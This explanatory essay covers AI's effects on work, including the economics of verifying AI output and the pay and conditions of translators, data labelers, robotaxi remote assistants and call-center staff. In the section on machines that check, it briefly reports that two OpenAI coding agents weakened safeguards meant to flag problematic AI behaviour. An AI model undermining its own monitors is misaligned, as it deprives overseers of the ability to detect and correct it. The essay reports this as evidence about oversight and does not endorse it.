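Horses also benefited from new machines for a long time. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote in 2015 that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railroads replaced horses on long journeys but brought more passengers and freight to stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. After cars, trucks and tractors arrived, the number of horses fell to about three million by 1960.

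Short-distance hauling and farm work were among the last large tasks that horses lost to machines. Some smaller jobs lasted longer, and a few ponies still worked in British coal mines in the 1990s. The number of horses in the United States has since partly recovered to more than six million, but people keep most of them for riding, shows and racing.

The best argument for applying this to people is that horses lost their work despite a long period of rising demand, once engines could do their remaining tasks. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always a wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it no longer covered their feed. Farmers also had another reason to replace them, because roughly a quarter of American cropland in the 1910s grew feed for horses and mules, and tractors let farmers use that land for something else.

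Restrepo's reason for expecting workers to gain from AGI depends on this point. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive market they should earn at least as much in total. Horses could not have done this without land, and Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages fails if people have to compete with AI for other scarce resources. He expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh, however, find that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals could hold back growth and make wages collapse.

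Simon had given an economic argument against the comparison in a 1965 book. As Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains, average wages should rise if machinery gets cheaper relative to consumer goods, because cheap machinery makes workers more productive and companies then compete to hire them. The argument works well if labor is the main scarce resource, but less well if land, energy or minerals are scarce too.

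People are also far more versatile than horses, which were used mostly for their strength. When machines took over spinning, many spinners learned to weave. This versatility is a strong reason to doubt the comparison with horses as long as machines leave some valuable tasks undone, but it would do little to protect workers from a machine that can learn any new task as quickly as a person.

The biggest difference between people and horses is that people can own machines and vote. A horse had no claim on what a tractor produced, but people can receive income from shares, pensions or taxes on the owners of computing power, so they could live well even if their labor were worth very little. Someone without any such income would still depend on a wage.

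## Checking AI output

The AI systems of 2026 still make mistakes, and they produce text, code and scientific ideas faster than anyone can read them. Unlike Restrepo, some economists expect checking this output to become the main task left to people.

### Cheap drafts and expensive checks

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn from more data. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show up. As the gap widens, AI can do more work that nobody can afford to check.

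Checking AI output can become the main human task and still leave people with much less work overall. Suppose a consultant paid $50 an hour takes ten hours to write a report, and a colleague on the same pay takes an hour to check it. Checking is 9 percent of the $550 cost. If AI writes the report for $1, checking is 98 percent of the $51 cost. But people now spend one hour on each report instead of eleven, so the firm has to sell eleven times as many reports to keep both of them fully employed.

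Combining the two costs gives four kinds of work:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people verify it | AI does the work and much of it goes out unverified |
| Expensive to automate | People do the work and others can judge it | People do the work, relying on judgment that others can't easily verify |

Catalini and colleagues use this scheme to argue that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because a user can judge the result in seconds. They worry most about long, high-stakes tasks in the top right corner of the table, where a company may gain by skipping the check.

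Suppose one output in a hundred contains an error that does $10,000 of harm, and it takes $50 to check each output and catch such errors. Each check prevents $100 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But if customers and the public bear 70 percent of the harm, each check saves the company only $30, so the company has a reason not to check. This is why Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay for such failures. They also expect high profits for firms that can vouch for AI output and insure it.

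Catalini and colleagues reject Restrepo's conclusion that the economy won't miss human workers. They think people will still have to set goals, verify results and take responsibility for them. Their whole argument depends on the cost of checking staying tied to human time. They accept that better tools could lower this cost, for instance by giving an expert a short summary of what an AI system did. They are much more skeptical of letting AI check AI, because both systems may miss the same errors.

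### What share of output someone checks

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar argument in a more testable form. It distinguishes execution, which is producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which is checking it. In the model, AI keeps reducing the human labor that execution needs, but a fixed part of evaluation stays human because someone has to certify the result and answer for it.

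Jobs with more execution work should then shrink more. Suppose half of all evaluation labor stays human and AI cuts the human labor in execution by 10 percent. For the same output, a job with 60 percent execution tasks loses 7.5 percent of its labor, and a job with 40 percent loses 5.7 percent.

Cheaper execution also means more output to check. Gan's formula for the share that passes through some kind of check can be written as:

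checked share = m + (1 − m) × c

Here m is the share of AI output that a mechanical test can check, which stays the same as output grows, and c is the share of the rest that staff have time to check. Suppose AI produces 100 documents a day, software can check 20 of them, and staff can check 40 of the other 80. Then m is 0.2, c is 0.5, and the checked share is 60 percent. If output doubles, software checks 40 documents, but staff still check only 40 of the remaining 160. The checked share falls to 40 percent, and the number of unchecked documents triples from 40 to 120.

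The company could get back to 60 percent by doubling its checking staff or by finding a mechanical test for another 40 documents. It might not need to do either, because the formula treats all documents alike. If staff can tell which ones probably contain serious errors, they may catch most of those errors by checking 40 percent of the output.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI research conference, publishes its reviews, so Gan could observe both output and checking there. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The total number of reviews rose even faster, because reviews per paper increased from three to almost four. The conference achieved this partly by requiring, since 2025, that every submission have an author who has registered to review.

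The individual reviews may have become less careful. Their average length dropped from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. Reviewers' confidence in their judgments also fell, but mostly by 2023, which is too early for AI-written papers to explain much of it.

Gan also compared theoretical papers, whose proofs someone has to read, with papers that report benchmark results, which a reviewer could in principle check by rerunning the code. The link between review scores and later citations weakened by about the same amount in both groups. If mechanical checking had relieved the reviewers, the link should have weakened less for the benchmark papers. ICLR's reviewers don't rerun the code, so the possibility of a mechanical check didn't reduce their work.

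### No clear shift from producing to judging

To find out whether employment has moved toward evaluation, Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET on how much each task consists of producing something. Four people independently scored a random sample of 200 tasks. Their average correlated at 0.81 with the model's scores, although any two of them differed by about 24 points on a 100-point scale. Among white-collar occupations, programmers and mathematicians did relatively more execution, and financial examiners and underwriters did relatively more evaluation.

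Execution-heavy white-collar occupations grew more slowly, but this pattern began before language models. The table shows how much more slowly employment grew each year in occupations whose execution share was 10 percentage points higher.

| Period | Difference in annual growth |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | −0.9 percentage points |
| 2016–2019 | −1.4 |
| 2019–2022 | −1.0 |
| 2022–2025 | −1.4 |

Gan found no break after 2022, but the test could have detected only a change almost as large as the gap. Most of the gap comes from differences between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and health care. When Gan compared occupations within the same group, the estimate for 2019–2025 fell by four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant.

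The test by seniority also found no effect. Beginners probably do more execution than senior workers, so under the model they should lose more work. But between 2019 and 2025, employment among people aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy occupations did not fall relative to employment among people aged 35 to 64. The data cover only people who are working or looking for work and leave out graduates who never entered an occupation, so the test could easily miss a slowdown in hiring.

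Wages grew about 1 percent more over six years where the execution share was 10 percentage points higher. A simple fall in demand doesn't explain this either. As with the bookkeepers, average pay may have risen because lower-paid workers left.

In the most suggestive result, employment fell by an average of 4.6 percent between 2022 and 2025 in occupations that combine a lot of execution with heavy use of Anthropic's AI, Claude. It grew 6.9 percent in occupations low on both measures. Even for this result, Gan could not show that the combination had more effect than the two traits would have had separately. These data offer little evidence so far that AI has moved jobs from producing to checking.

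### Backlogs in science and software

Most evidence that checking is scarce comes from people who use AI heavily. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 British and American scientists conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

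AI saved these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, but they had to spend some of that time checking its output. Among those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. The other 54 percent spent a quarter or less, which is at most an hour and three-quarters for someone who saved seven hours.

The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also sells AI, so it has an interest in the results. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers didn't assess how good the untested hypotheses were. Codreanu thought many were probably worth considering, but little would be lost if weak ones went untested.

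The work needed to clear the backlog depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that such experiments remain slow and expensive, so scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis unless they have good reason to expect a result. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. This bottleneck creates more work for people who run experiments than for people who read AI output.

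Scientists appear to question only some of what AI tells them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more expertise. They may have checked other answers on their own, which the messages wouldn't show.

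AI has made software security flaws much easier to find than to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the total had a fix.

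A company with enough staff and money can do much better. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. According to a November 2026 report by the technology site Clubic, attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of flaws, and this share has barely changed as the total has surged. The most valuable human skill here may therefore be deciding which flaws to fix first.

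### Machines that check

The idea that checking will keep requiring a lot of human work is least convincing in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need more than 23 working years to finish. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release.

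People still had to make sure that the statement the computer checked was the Riemann hypothesis. That takes expertise, but the statement is tiny compared with the proof, and nobody has to check it again when the proof gets longer. In Gan's terms, m is close to 1 for such a proof, so more output adds little work for human checkers.

Few other fields have such complete rules. Automatic tests of code cover only what somebody thought to test, and a program can pass them all and still be useless if the customer needed something different from what the specification describes. People may be able to let machines check code against a specification long before they can let machines check whether the specification meets the customer's needs.

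AI can also do checking that nobody can reduce to formal rules. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October the agents succeeded without human help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

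At least in this company, monitoring a process is easier to automate than some kinds of production. This counts against the expectation that oversight will be the last human task. However, the two figures don't compare tasks of equal difficulty, and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. With a success rate of 79 percent, about one monitoring task in five still failed or needed a person.

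Using a second AI system to check the first helps much less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, and the checker normally catches 90 percent of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 10 errors remain. But if half of the errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, the checker misses all 50 of those and another 5 of the rest, so 55 remain. A manager who looked only at the normal catch rate would expect less than a fifth of the errors that actually remain.

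An AI system can also interfere with the checks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Someone outside the system then has to check that the safeguards still work, although this may take far fewer people than checking all of the system's output.

### Where the next checkers would come from

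Many people learn to judge work by first doing it badly. A junior lawyer drafts contracts and a senior one marks the mistakes, until the junior can spot them unaided. If AI writes the drafts, a law firm may hire fewer juniors and later have too few people who can check a contract. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite Matt Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which trainees got so little practice with the new equipment that some had to learn through unofficial routes.

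The best-known evidence of a decline in junior work comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025). They used payroll records to show that after late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent in occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while pay barely changed. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them with their own work.

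Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) used the career histories of about 65 million American workers to compare companies that had adopted AI with other companies. They identified adopters by their job advertisements for people to integrate AI into the business. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at the adopters had fallen about 9 percent relative to the other companies, while senior employment didn't change abruptly. The adopters had mostly slowed their hiring of juniors rather than let more of them go. This could explain why Gan's test by age found nothing, since it doesn't measure hiring.

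Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) question whether AI is responsible for the decline in hiring beginners. Occupations exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and employers may have become less willing to hire beginners they rarely see in person. When Lambert and Schindler included both explanations in the same analysis of hiring, the estimated effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained.

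This objection applies most directly to studies that compare occupations, including Gan's. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared companies, but the companies that adopted AI early may also have had more remote staff. It seems fairly clear that junior hiring fell in these occupations, but much less clear how much AI contributed. Whatever the cause, hiring fewer juniors reduces the future supply of checkers.

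Any shortage would take a long time to appear. Gan models the number of senior evaluators as those who stay from one year to the next plus the juniors who finish their training. Suppose a profession has 1,000 seniors, and each year 33 leave and are replaced by 33 people who started ten years earlier. If companies now hire 16 percent fewer juniors, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for ten years. After that, only about 28 people a year become seniors, and the total slowly falls toward 840. It is still around 920 31 years after the hiring cut.

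By then AI may do most of the checking, so the shortage might never matter. If it does, employers will have had little warning, and training a new senior will take another ten years. Gan also expects seniors who had less practice to have worse judgment, but nobody can test this until the affected juniors become seniors.

Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost practice with AI-generated exercises. This could work, as simulators do for pilots, but the harder problem is who would pay. Like the Lowell mills, companies risk losing beginners before recovering the cost of their training, because a rival can hire them as soon as they are useful. Experienced checkers, meanwhile, may be producing the examples that train a machine to replace them each time they record why an output is wrong, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse".

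### Radiologists

Radiologists already work alongside AI that examines the same scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, American radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. After inflation, the increase was roughly 9 percent. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and hospitals had trouble filling vacancies. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists treating patients on Medicare, the US health program for older people, in 2023.

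Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Radiologists also decide how to carry out a scan, discuss results with other doctors and teach trainees. Even software that interpreted every image perfectly would leave them much of this other work.

Radiologists' high pay has little to do with AI. A new radiologist needs more than a decade of training after high school, the number of training places is limited, and hospitals want a doctor to sign the report. Demand for scans has also kept growing. Radiologists had most of these advantages before they had any AI output to check, so their pay doesn't show that checking AI is valuable in itself.

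People are also not always good at using AI. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), seeing an AI system's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that assigning a case either to the AI or to a radiologist would usually be better than having a radiologist use the AI's advice.

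Other radiologists have trusted AI too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms, or breast X-rays, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified 80 percent of the images correctly, and the most experienced 82 percent. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20 percent correctly, and the most experienced 45 percent. Experience helped radiologists catch wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced misclassified more than half of those images.

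In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, led by Kristina Lång at Lund University, used AI to decide how much human checking each image needed. The AI scored each image for risk, and usually only the riskiest went to two radiologists. This cut the number of readings by 44 percent, and the radiologists found 29 percent more cancers. Results published in January 2026 also showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance.

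Here AI removed a task that was itself a check, the second reading of low-risk images. Sweden was short of radiologists and had other work for them. But the number of women due for screening doesn't rise when reading their mammograms takes less time, so a screening program that adopts this system needs fewer radiologist hours.

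## Pay and conditions in support work around AI

Most people who support AI systems have neither high pay nor a protected profession, both of which radiologists had long before AI could read scans. They correct machine translations, grade chatbots' answers, advise driverless cars and take the calls that automated systems can't handle. Many are contractors paid by the word or the task, much as the Lowell weavers were paid by the piece.

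### Translators who correct machine drafts

In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's draft by checking it against the original text. Doing this properly takes nearly as much knowledge of both languages as translating from scratch, because a fluent sentence can leave out a "not" from the original. According to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report, translators find constantly comparing two texts tiring.

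Hult (2026), in *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"*, gives typical rates of 5 to 15 cents a word for post-editing and 15 to 30 cents for human translation. The effect on income depends on speed:

hourly pay = rate per word × words per hour

Hult puts post-editing rates at 50 to 70 percent of what translation used to pay, so a translator has to work 43 to 100 percent faster to earn the same. One subtitle translator told the Financial Times that an agency had cut pay from about $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. That translator would have to work more than three times as fast to keep the same income.

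A lower rate per word can still leave a translator better off. The *Fair Rate Policy* of the translation company Translated gives the example of a translator who earns €24 an hour for 600 words. If better machine drafts let her finish 900 words in that hour, she earns €30. Her rate per word falls by 17 percent, but her hourly pay rises by 25 percent.

In a 2024 experiment, the economist Ali Merali tested how AI affected the speed of 300 professional translators. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their AI assistant cut the time they took by about 12 percent and raised their earnings per minute by about 16 percent. But agencies often lower the price of a task as translators get faster, and Merali didn't. The less skilled translators gained about four times as much speed as the others, which makes experts easier to replace, as Autor and Thompson's expertise model would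 predict.

Machine translation was already limiting translators' employment before language models arrived. In a 2025 study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American job markets with different levels of Google Translate use. They estimated that without machine translation, the country would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023, a large number for an occupation with fewer than 80,000 people, even including interpreters.

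The pressure seems to have grown since. BeTranslated's *Most Profitable Languages for Translators in 2026* cites a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, in which 36 percent of translators said they had lost work to AI and 43 percent said their income had fallen. In a 2025 European survey, 27 percent of freelancers said nearly all their work was post-editing. Translators with a grievance may be more likely to answer such surveys, but the results are consistent with the fall in rates.

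Some translators refuse to charge less for post-editing, which means correcting machine translations. In a survey by the translation company GTS Translation, about half gave no discount, and most of the others took 10 to 30 percent off. But refusing works only if the client can't easily find someone else. *Freelance Translator Rates*, which uses a 2023 survey of British translators, reports that many did not regularly raise their prices because they feared losing clients.

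Legal and medical specialists have held their rates better, according to GTS Translation. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) cites interviews with experts at the expensive end of the market, where translators used machine drafts far less than the researchers had expected.

### Labeling data and training models

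Translation software learned from people's translations, and many other AI systems depend on examples that people have labeled or written. In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri described the people who do this work online, unseen by customers. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and the app's security check can't match his face to the photo on file. A worker in India compares the two pictures, and her answer decides whether he can keep driving.

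Gray and Suri called the general pattern "the paradox of automation's last mile". Each advance creates tasks just beyond what machines can do. People do these tasks until machines can do them, and then new ones appear. About 49,000 people in 167 countries worked on ImageNet, the photo collection that helped start the AI boom of the 2010s. Software trained on such collections can now label ordinary photos by itself.

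The pay was usually poor. Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018) tracked 2,676 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. Workers earned nothing for the time they spent searching for tasks or doing tasks that the client then rejected.

Language models created a new version of this work, in which people rank a model's answers or write better ones. Asplund reports in *LinkedIn for data labelers* that AI companies first hired contractors in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines for about $1 an hour, and later wanted lawyers, doctors and physicists. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, is one of the largest suppliers of such experts. Its *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) estimates AI trainers' pay in the United States from job listings, and the research firm Sacra reports what Mercor's own experts earn.

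| Work | Reported pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Small online tasks on Mechanical Turk (Hara and colleagues, 2018) | About $2 |
| Early language-model work in Kenya and the Philippines (Asplund) | About $1 |
| US AI trainers, lowest-paid quarter, early 2026 (Mercor) | $18.50–$21 |
| US AI trainers, median (Mercor) | $25–$33 |
| US AI trainers, top tenth (Mercor) | $100 or more |
| Mercor's experts, average (Sacra) | More than $85 |

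High hourly pay doesn't guarantee a good income. According to the recruiting company Pin, Mercor had more than 30,000 experts who earned an average of $95 an hour, and it paid them more than $1.5 million a day. These figures imply about 16,000 hours of work a day, or roughly half an hour for each expert. Some probably worked full weeks while many had no work. Pin's larger counts, such as 700,000 contractors for Outlier and over a million for Appen, are also a poor guide to how many people make a living this way.

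Demand for trainers shifted toward experts because the models improved. Almost anyone could correct an early chatbot, but a trainer now has to know something the model gets wrong. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general trainers and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Two months later, contractors reported that Mercor had ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and invited them to join a similar one at $16.

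Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls model training the one clear example of new work that AI has created. Experts' pay for this work has risen because fewer people can correct the models as they improve, but that pay could end once the models match the experts too. The work may last longest in fields where AI companies can't quickly test an answer without an expert.

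### Remote assistants for driverless cars

When a driverless taxi comes to a closed road where a police officer is waving traffic away, it can request help from a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and suggests a route. The car's software then accepts or rejects the suggestion. At most companies the assistant can't steer or brake, but Tesla lets its assistants drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

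Waymo (2026), the largest American operator, reported in February that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo may have had only about ten cars for each assistant it employed. At 400,000 rides a week, each hour of an assistant's time supported 34 rides, while a taxi driver might complete two or three in an hour.

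The number of cars per assistant appears to have risen. In 2023 Cruise, a competitor that General Motors later shut down, said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and its cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At that rate, one person could have helped at most 25 to 50 cars, by the same arithmetic as for weavers and looms. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud 2026) repeats a New York Times figure of 1.5 workers per Cruise car, but that included other support staff. In China, regulators long required one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, and have since relaxed the rule.

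How often cars need remote help is harder to establish. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies in a 2026 inquiry, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did write in its letter to Markey that requests per mile were falling and that the car usually solved the problem before anyone answered. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles had accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6 percent now. This shows that its cars learned to get around such obstacles, but not how much help they need in total.

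Waymo also has to employ enough assistants for days when unusually many cars need help. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo told California regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point that afternoon or evening. It also said that its cars may send a request for an assistant to confirm that they can cross an intersection where the lights are out. If 400 cars had sent requests at once, each of 70 assistants would have had almost six to answer. Waymo said afterward that a surge of requests had delayed some responses and added to the traffic jams.

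Expansion also brings new problems. By June 2026, Waymo had 3,500 cars and was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). In August, when Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

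The companies require a driver's license and usually a clean driving record, and training takes weeks or months. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong describes about a month of training at China's Pony.ai, followed by about six months of work under an experienced colleague. The companies' letters to Markey describe quite different working conditions. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, has 12-hour shifts but offers its assistants bonuses and company shares. May Mobility gives a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, as a call center might, and immediately suspends an assistant's certification after a mistake. The letters don't mention wages, which Markey hadn't asked about.

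These assistants can affect safety but have little bargaining power. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. If one of Waymo's four centers goes down, the company's system automatically sends the work to another, so a strike at one site might not stop many cars. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. The senior team that deals with collisions and the police is entirely in the United States and would be harder to replace.

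Wong reports that Goldman Sachs expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from 7,000 in 2025 to about six million by 2035, and the number of cars per remote worker to rise from 6 to 26. That would mean about 230,000 remote jobs, up from roughly 1,200. If there were still 6 cars per worker, there would be a million. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the industry has been wrong to expect these jobs to disappear soon.

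Most of the support work happens in garages and depots. Waymo told Markey that its assistants were few compared with its mechanics, electricians, cleaners and guards. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker about what passengers leave on the back seats. Robotaxis have turned some of this cleaning, once a small part of a taxi driver's job, into a separate occupation.

### The calls that still reach people

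Call centers employ many more people, but their workforce has started to shrink. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The latest eight quarterly readings were all lower than a year earlier, which was true of none of the previous 62, going back to 2009.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to government figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The trade magazine also reports that 30 to 45 percent of contact center workers leave each year. Employers can therefore cut staff without layoffs, and they still have to hire more than 750,000 people a year.

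By contrast, Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that call center employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, presents this as evidence against the idea that AI is replacing these workers. But most of that period came before companies could use language models to answer customers, and some of the jobs may have moved from richer countries, so growth in the Philippines is compatible with a worldwide decline.

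Companies have a strong financial reason to automate support calls. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* estimates that a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10 and predicts that AI will handle one for pennies. It also reports that some companies rehired staff soon after replacing them, and that customers strongly prefer to deal with people. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 gives customers of large companies the right to ask for a person.

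Machines usually take the simple calls first, such as questions about a bill or a delivery. People get the disputes, the suspected frauds and the customers already frustrated by a chatbot. Suppose 60 of every 100 calls take three minutes each and the other 40 take 18 minutes. If AI answers the first group, it handles 60 percent of the calls but saves only 20 percent of the staff's time. This could be one reason employment has fallen slowly. In this example, the average call that reaches a person also becomes twice as long, and agents no longer get easy calls between the hard ones.

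Harder calls don't necessarily bring higher pay. American customer service representatives earned a median of about $20 an hour in 2024, and new agents in the Philippines typically earn a few hundred dollars a month. AI can also help beginners with the difficult calls. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines. About a third received suggestions from an AI system trained on past conversations. Agents with the AI resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average than those without it, and the least experienced gained the most. The system learned what to suggest from the best agents' conversations, but those agents gained little from using it.

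### Attempts to organize and sue

Some data workers have won raises, though keeping the work has been harder. In January 2023, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, people who rated Google's search results for the contractor Appen won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. A year later, Google announced that it was ending its contract with Appen, which the union estimated affected at least 2,000 workers. The decision shows how easily Google could do without a particular contractor's staff, though it doesn't prove that the company was punishing them.

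In 2025 another contractor, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products. Some workers linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay and conditions, and two complained to the National Labor Relations Board. Wired reported that GlobalLogic appeared to be using the evaluators' work to train an AI system that could replace them.

Workers' lawsuits have moved slowly. In 2023 more than 180 content moderators in Kenya sued Meta and its contractors over their dismissal. In September 2024 a Kenyan appeals court rejected Meta's argument that the country's courts had no authority over it. In the United States, contractors have sued Scale AI since December 2024, claiming that it should have treated them as employees. The Labor Department dropped its investigation of the company in May 2025.

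A conventional union got a faster result in Australia. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 call center jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision before the national labor tribunal and said calls were increasing. The bank apologized and reversed the cuts in August. These workers were employees with a recognized union, and the bank needed them to answer the phones that week. An AI company that loses some of its labelers can often send the same tasks to another supplier, so its loss in the bargaining formula is very small.

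### Good openings or short-lived ones

Supporters of these jobs can point to people who moved up. Wong describes a driving instructor who joined Pony.ai in 2021 to ride in its test cars and take over when they failed, which happened five or six times a day. When the company took people out of the cars, he became a remote assistant, and he now leads a team. Aurora has retrained some of its commercial truck drivers as assistants. Revelio Labs describes call centers as one of the most reliable routes into formal office work in poorer countries.

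Gray and Suri found that many online workers valued choosing their own hours, especially those who cared for relatives or couldn't find regular work nearby. A physicist who earns $85 an hour training models for a few evenings may not mind if the work ends next year.

Wong's interviewees all still worked for Pony.ai, however, and most had been promoted, so they may not be typical. Their experience also shows how quickly tasks disappear. Assistants used to help cars get around parked vehicles and street-cleaning trucks, but the cars now usually manage alone. Motional told Markey that it can use the routes its assistants have reviewed as training data to reduce the need for assistance. It is reasonable for companies to stop paying for help their cars no longer need, but the workers have no claim on the savings they helped to create.

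The difference is partly in what happens to workers when their task ends. Pony.ai's assistants kept their jobs as their work shifted from road problems toward helping passengers. A contractor whose labeling project ends goes unpaid until they find another.

Whether the job is an improvement also depends on what the worker did before. Remote assistance may be a step up for a former safety driver, and online tasks may be the only paid work that fits around caring for a child. Translators are in a worse position, because many already had skilled work with flexible hours, and post-editing gives them much the same working life at a lower rate per word.
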